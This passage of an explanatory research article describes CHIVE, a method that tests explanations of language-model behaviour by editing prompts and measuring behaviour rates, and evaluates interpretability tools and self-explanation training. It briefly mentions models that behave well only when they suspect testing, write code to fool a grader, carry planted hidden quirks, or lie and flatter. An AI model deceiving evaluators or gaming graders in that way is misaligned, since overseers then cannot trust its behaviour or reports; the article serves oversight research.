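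But giving a model its explanation makes the explanation an instruction rather than a description of what the model does. The medical explanations include the suggestions themselves, so the model could just repeat them. In the caffeine example, a model that had just read advice about warming up would probably include it, and the score would be 1.00 even though the original expectation was unreasonable. The check therefore can't show whether an explanation was unfaithful or shouldn't have been applied to the question. The score would also be 1.00 if GPT-4 Turbo had left out a symptom when splitting the explanation, because the suggestions would still be in the prompt.

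The check also doesn't test whether a false explanation gets a low score. For yes/no questions, Chen and colleagues forced models to justify answers the models had not given, and precision fell by more than half. An equivalent test for summaries would use an explanation that names elements the model usually omits, such as background history and minor figures, and score it on articles that contain them.

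A word limit would make it harder for a poor explanation of a summary to pass. If the model has only ten words to summarize the Ashby article, it can't include all five units. An explanation that ranks the parents' reaction above the starting date then makes a risky prediction about which of the two the summary will keep. A reader who knows only that summaries include the main decision couldn't make that prediction.

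## Testing explanations of specific behaviours in free-text replies

A checklist of expected content has to cover a whole reply, so its result depends on how the testers split up the explanation. A tester can instead choose one describable behaviour, such as whether a summary of the council meeting is mainly about the road repairs, and ignore the rest of the text. The model still writes freely, but each reply either shows the behaviour or doesn't. The behaviour rate is the share of replies that show it. An explanation of the behaviour implies that some edits to the prompt will change this rate and others won't.

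In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues released CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that looks for odd behaviour in replies to real prompts and edits the prompts to find the cause. In one example, Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, was asked to explain a 50-line animation script. The script's function randomNum(max, min) multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), the rounded number is between 0 and 9, so the result is between 2 and 11, but Gemma usually claimed it was between 2 and 9.

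### The four stages

1. Sample. The explained model answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Screen. Claude Opus 4.6 reads all the replies to a prompt and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It then writes a yes/no question about a single reply. For Gemma's mistake, the question is roughly whether the reply treats max as the top of the function's range.
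3. Investigate. Opus 4.6 edits the prompt to test possible causes, about 10 to 15 times. The explained model answers each edited prompt 30 times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the yes/no question for every reply. The question stays the same throughout, so the rates are comparable.
4. Verify. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, from 1 to 10. Karvonen and colleagues average five such scores and keep investigations that reach 8.

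Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 replies to the original prompt. After the investigator renamed max and min to a and b and changed nothing else in the script, Gemma made it in 1 of 30. This supports the explanation that the names caused the mistake.

### From rates to labels

Karvonen and colleagues use the experiments to write claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour rate by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard the claims in between. Each investigation provides up to two true claims and two false ones. The false claims are plausible because they come from causes the investigator thought worth testing.

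Here are the published results for randomNum, with the label that each change would receive:

| Edit | Replies with the mistake | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% | True |
| Rename only max, to a | 17% | True |
| Rename only min, to offset | 7% | True |
| Rename them to range and offset | 20% | True |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% | Discarded |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43% | Discarded |
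| Add a comment on what each parameter does | 73% | False |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | False |

The table shows much more detail than the single edit did. Changing either name removes most of the mistakes, so they seem to depend on both names. The words "upper" and "lower" have some of the same effect.

The investigator's written conclusions are less reliable than the rates. For example, it said it had refuted the idea that Gemma was avoiding pointing out a bug, although asking about bugs halved the number of mistakes, which leaves the idea open. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong, so they base every label on measured rates.

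### Sampling error and the gap between thresholds

Thirty replies give only a rough estimate of a rate. If the true rate is p and the tester draws n replies, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 30, the standard error of a rate is √(0.25 / 30), or about 9 percentage points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of √(0.25 / 30 + 0.25 / 30), or about 13 points. An edit with no effect could therefore easily seem to change the rate by 10 points.

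Because there is a gap between the thresholds, few labels depend on this noise. If an edit truly lowers a rate from 65% to 35%, a single cut-off at 30 points would make the claim's label a matter of chance, whereas with the gap the testers would discard the claim more than 80% of the time. An edit with no effect would appear to change the rate by 50 points less than once in a thousand tries.

The test covers only large and negligible effects, so it can't show whether an explanation correctly identifies a moderate influence, such as that of the names "upper" and "lower". It also excludes some edits that completely eliminate a behaviour. If the behaviour originally occurs in 40% of replies, the fall is only 40 points, so the claim gets no label. Karvonen and colleagues note that studying rarer behaviours would take more replies. Reducing the standard error of a difference from 13 points to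 5, for example, would take 200 replies per prompt.

The baseline rates may also be slightly too high. The same 30 replies are used to select a behaviour and to measure how often it occurs, so a behaviour that was unusually common in that batch by chance is more likely to pass the screening. The measured rate would then tend to fall a little even after an edit that had no effect. Measuring the baseline on a fresh batch of replies to the unedited prompt would correct this, though the bias is probably small compared with the 50-point threshold.

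A tester can use the middle cases by asking for a forecast of the rate. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) does this with training questions made by CHIVE. If k of n replies to the edited prompt show the behaviour, the target is y = (k + ½) / (n + 1), and a forecast p scores 1 − (p − y)². In one example, an edit changed the count from 3 in 10 to 2 in 10, which makes the target 2.5 / 11, or 0.23. A forecast of 0.3 scores 0.99 and a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.67. With only 10 replies per prompt, the standard error of the difference between two rates near one half is 22 percentage points, so many of the targets are imprecise.

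### Testing a reason the model gave

We can also use behaviour rates to test the reasons a model gives for what it wrote. Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, with its written reasoning switched on. One prompt asked it to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a short story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 replies, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. The show was first in the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 replies.

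The show was just as famous at the end of the list, so fame alone can't explain the original rate. Picking two of the 14 shows at random would select any given show 14% of the time, or about 4 times in 30, so there is no sign that fame had any influence after the show was moved. Other differences between the stories don't affect this result.

### Tools that read a model's internal activity

Karvonen and colleagues used the labelled claims to test three tools that read a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write these descriptions and another to reconstruct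 the activation from them. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into a small number of features, each with a short description.

A predictor model read a conversation and one claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. It did this with and without a tool, which it could use up to five times. Researchers make the same comparison when they subtract a simulator's accuracy without an explanation from its accuracy with one. The table gives the AUROC for claims about Gemma. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

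| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two of them made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools didn't help with claims about Qwen 3 8B either. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but the results did not improve.

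The tools did change the predictors' answers. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. But the natural-language autoencoder produced descriptions about famous streamers, so Opus concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and lowered its estimate that the edit would matter from 0.56 to 0.32.

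Such descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. A judge model checked 479 true claims and found the cause explicitly stated for only three. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus predicted more often that edits would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

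These results contrast with those of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who found that their autoencoder helped AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because training a model to have a hidden quirk can leave noticeable traces in its activations that are unrelated to the prompt. Natural behaviours are usually caused by something in the prompt, which the predictor can already read.

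### Training models to predict the effect of an edit

The same claims can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen 3 8B and Qwen 3.5 397B to read one of their own conversations and answer yes or no to a claim about an edit. On claims from new investigations, both models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without this training.

The skill also carried over to planted cues, which were not a target of the training. The models had to say whether removing a cue would change their answer. The published error rates imply these accuracies, in percent, where guessing would score 50:

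| Explained model and cue | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B, user's opinion on a moral question | 50.0 | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B, hint in an exam question | 50.0 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B, user's opinion on a moral question | 50.0 | 55.5 | 64.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B, hint in an exam question | 59.0 | 72.0 | 79.5 |

Training improved the results, but unevenly. The larger model still recognised only 11% of the cases in which a user's opinion had changed its answer. Its AUROC was better than one would expect from its accuracy, because it ranked the cases fairly well but answered "no" too often.

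A model can get better at predicting its own behaviour without self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical data about Qwen, and Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The same held when both were trained on data about Llama. The models had probably learned which kinds of edit tend to change behaviour, which a model can also learn about another model.

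*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports the opposite. A version of Qwen 3.6 27B trained to answer questions about its own behaviour had an average AUROC of 0.907 on five tests, such as detecting lies and flattery. Two larger models from other families, trained on the same data about Qwen, reached only 0.684 and 0.647. However, GLM-5.3, another outside model, reached 0.828 by reading the conversations, without training for the task. The two larger models may therefore have learned the task badly, in which case their low scores would be weak evidence that Qwen has special access to its own workings.

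### Training models to explain themselves

An open-ended explanation would be more useful than a yes-or-no answer because it could include a cause nobody had thought to test. So Karvonen and colleagues also trained the two Qwen models to answer "why did you do that?" with the investigator's full report, including the causes, the supporting experiments and the rejected hypotheses.

With planted cues, the larger model's accuracy at attributing its answer to the cue only when the cue had mattered rose from 59% to 68% after training, compared with 64% for Opus 4.8. The smaller model didn't improve. It learned to mention the cue, but not to tell when the cue had mattered. After training, it attributed its answer to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the answer, and in 82% of the cases where it had made no difference.

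Karvonen and colleagues then gave the explanations to five simulators, which predicted the effects of edits in new investigations. Explanations from the untrained models didn't help. Those from the trained models helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific forecasts that were often wrong. A strong simulator could already predict fairly well from the conversation, so trusting a bad explanation could reduce its accuracy more.

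### What the filters remove

The main results cover only claims that passed three filters. The first used a judge model to remove claims with vague causes. The second repeated each experiment with a new version of the edit and dropped results that didn't recur. The third dropped edits that changed more than one thing. For Gemma, these filters and a step to balance true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294.

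Filtering the claims makes the labels more trustworthy but the sample less representative. A model's behaviour may often depend on several weak influences or on exact wording, and the filtered test excludes most such cases. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the main comparisons on all the claims. The tools still gave no improvement, and the trained models did slightly better than Opus, by 0.015 AUROC for the smaller model and 0.033 for the larger. The filters therefore don't explain the main findings, although the unfiltered labels are noisier.

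Redundant causes are a problem with or without filters, and they also complicate deletion tests. If either of two instructions is enough to produce a behaviour, an explanation that names both is correct, but a predictor using it may wrongly expect that removing one would stop the behaviour.

### Whether the judge counts the right thing

Every rate also depends on Sonnet's judgement of whether the behaviour occurred. If Sonnet misses some cases at random, the measured differences will shrink, but an edit with no effect won't appear to have one. It is more serious if an edit changes how easily Sonnet recognises the behaviour, because the measured rate could then change even when the behaviour is just as common as before.

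The randomNum example has this risk. The question Sonnet answers refers to min and max by name, and the key edit removes those names. A reply that wrongly gave the range as "from b to a" would contain the same mistake, but Sonnet might take the question literally and answer "no". Sonnet also answers "no" when a reply doesn't mention the range, so the rate could fall because Gemma stopped discussing it.

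The result for "upper" and "lower" makes a literal reading less likely, because those names don't appear in the question either, yet Sonnet found the mistake in 57% of the replies. A tester could find out by reading the 30 replies, or by using a question that doesn't depend on the names, such as whether the reply gives the wrong maximum for the inputs 10 and 2.

### Why predict what a tester could measure?

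Anyone who can run the edited prompt can see what happens without needing an explanation. This is also inexpensive. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1.90 per investigation on Opus, excluding the cost of running the explained model. They accept that predicting these results is not useful in itself.

They reply that the test is a proxy for cases that nobody can check. For example, Anthropic has used tools that read activations to investigate whether a model behaved well only because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. To check this, a tester would have to remove the suspicion and change nothing else. One of the researchers adds, in *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, that this can be extremely hard when the behaviour is serious harm, because it is difficult to write a realistic scenario in which a model has the chance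 to kill someone. With CHIVE, researchers can ask the same kind of question about behaviours whose causes a tester can verify, and a tool that fails on these should not yet be trusted on the harder ones.

The proxy is imperfect in ways that could favour predictors with or without the tools. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple mistakes or odd choices. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more clearly, which would make the tools more useful. CHIVE's causes are also, by design, features of the prompt that a reader can see and edit. This helps the predictor without tools and excludes causes with no clear counterpart in the prompt. On the other hand, simple causes with large effects should be the easiest to find.

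Another defence of the tools is that they suggest causes for people to test, even if the tools can't confirm those causes. Karvonen and colleagues examined four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a cause with their autoencoder. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data included translated prompts with untranslated replies. Given only a description of each behaviour, two older Claude models named the cause within three guesses at least 60% of the time. But the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made the guesses easier.

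In an online summary, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools should count only as "suggestive evidence" until the tools do better on tests like this one. They recommend checking the claims by experiment where possible and reporting what a reader could have worked out from the conversation alone. The tools may still become more necessary. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves a reader less evidence in the conversation.
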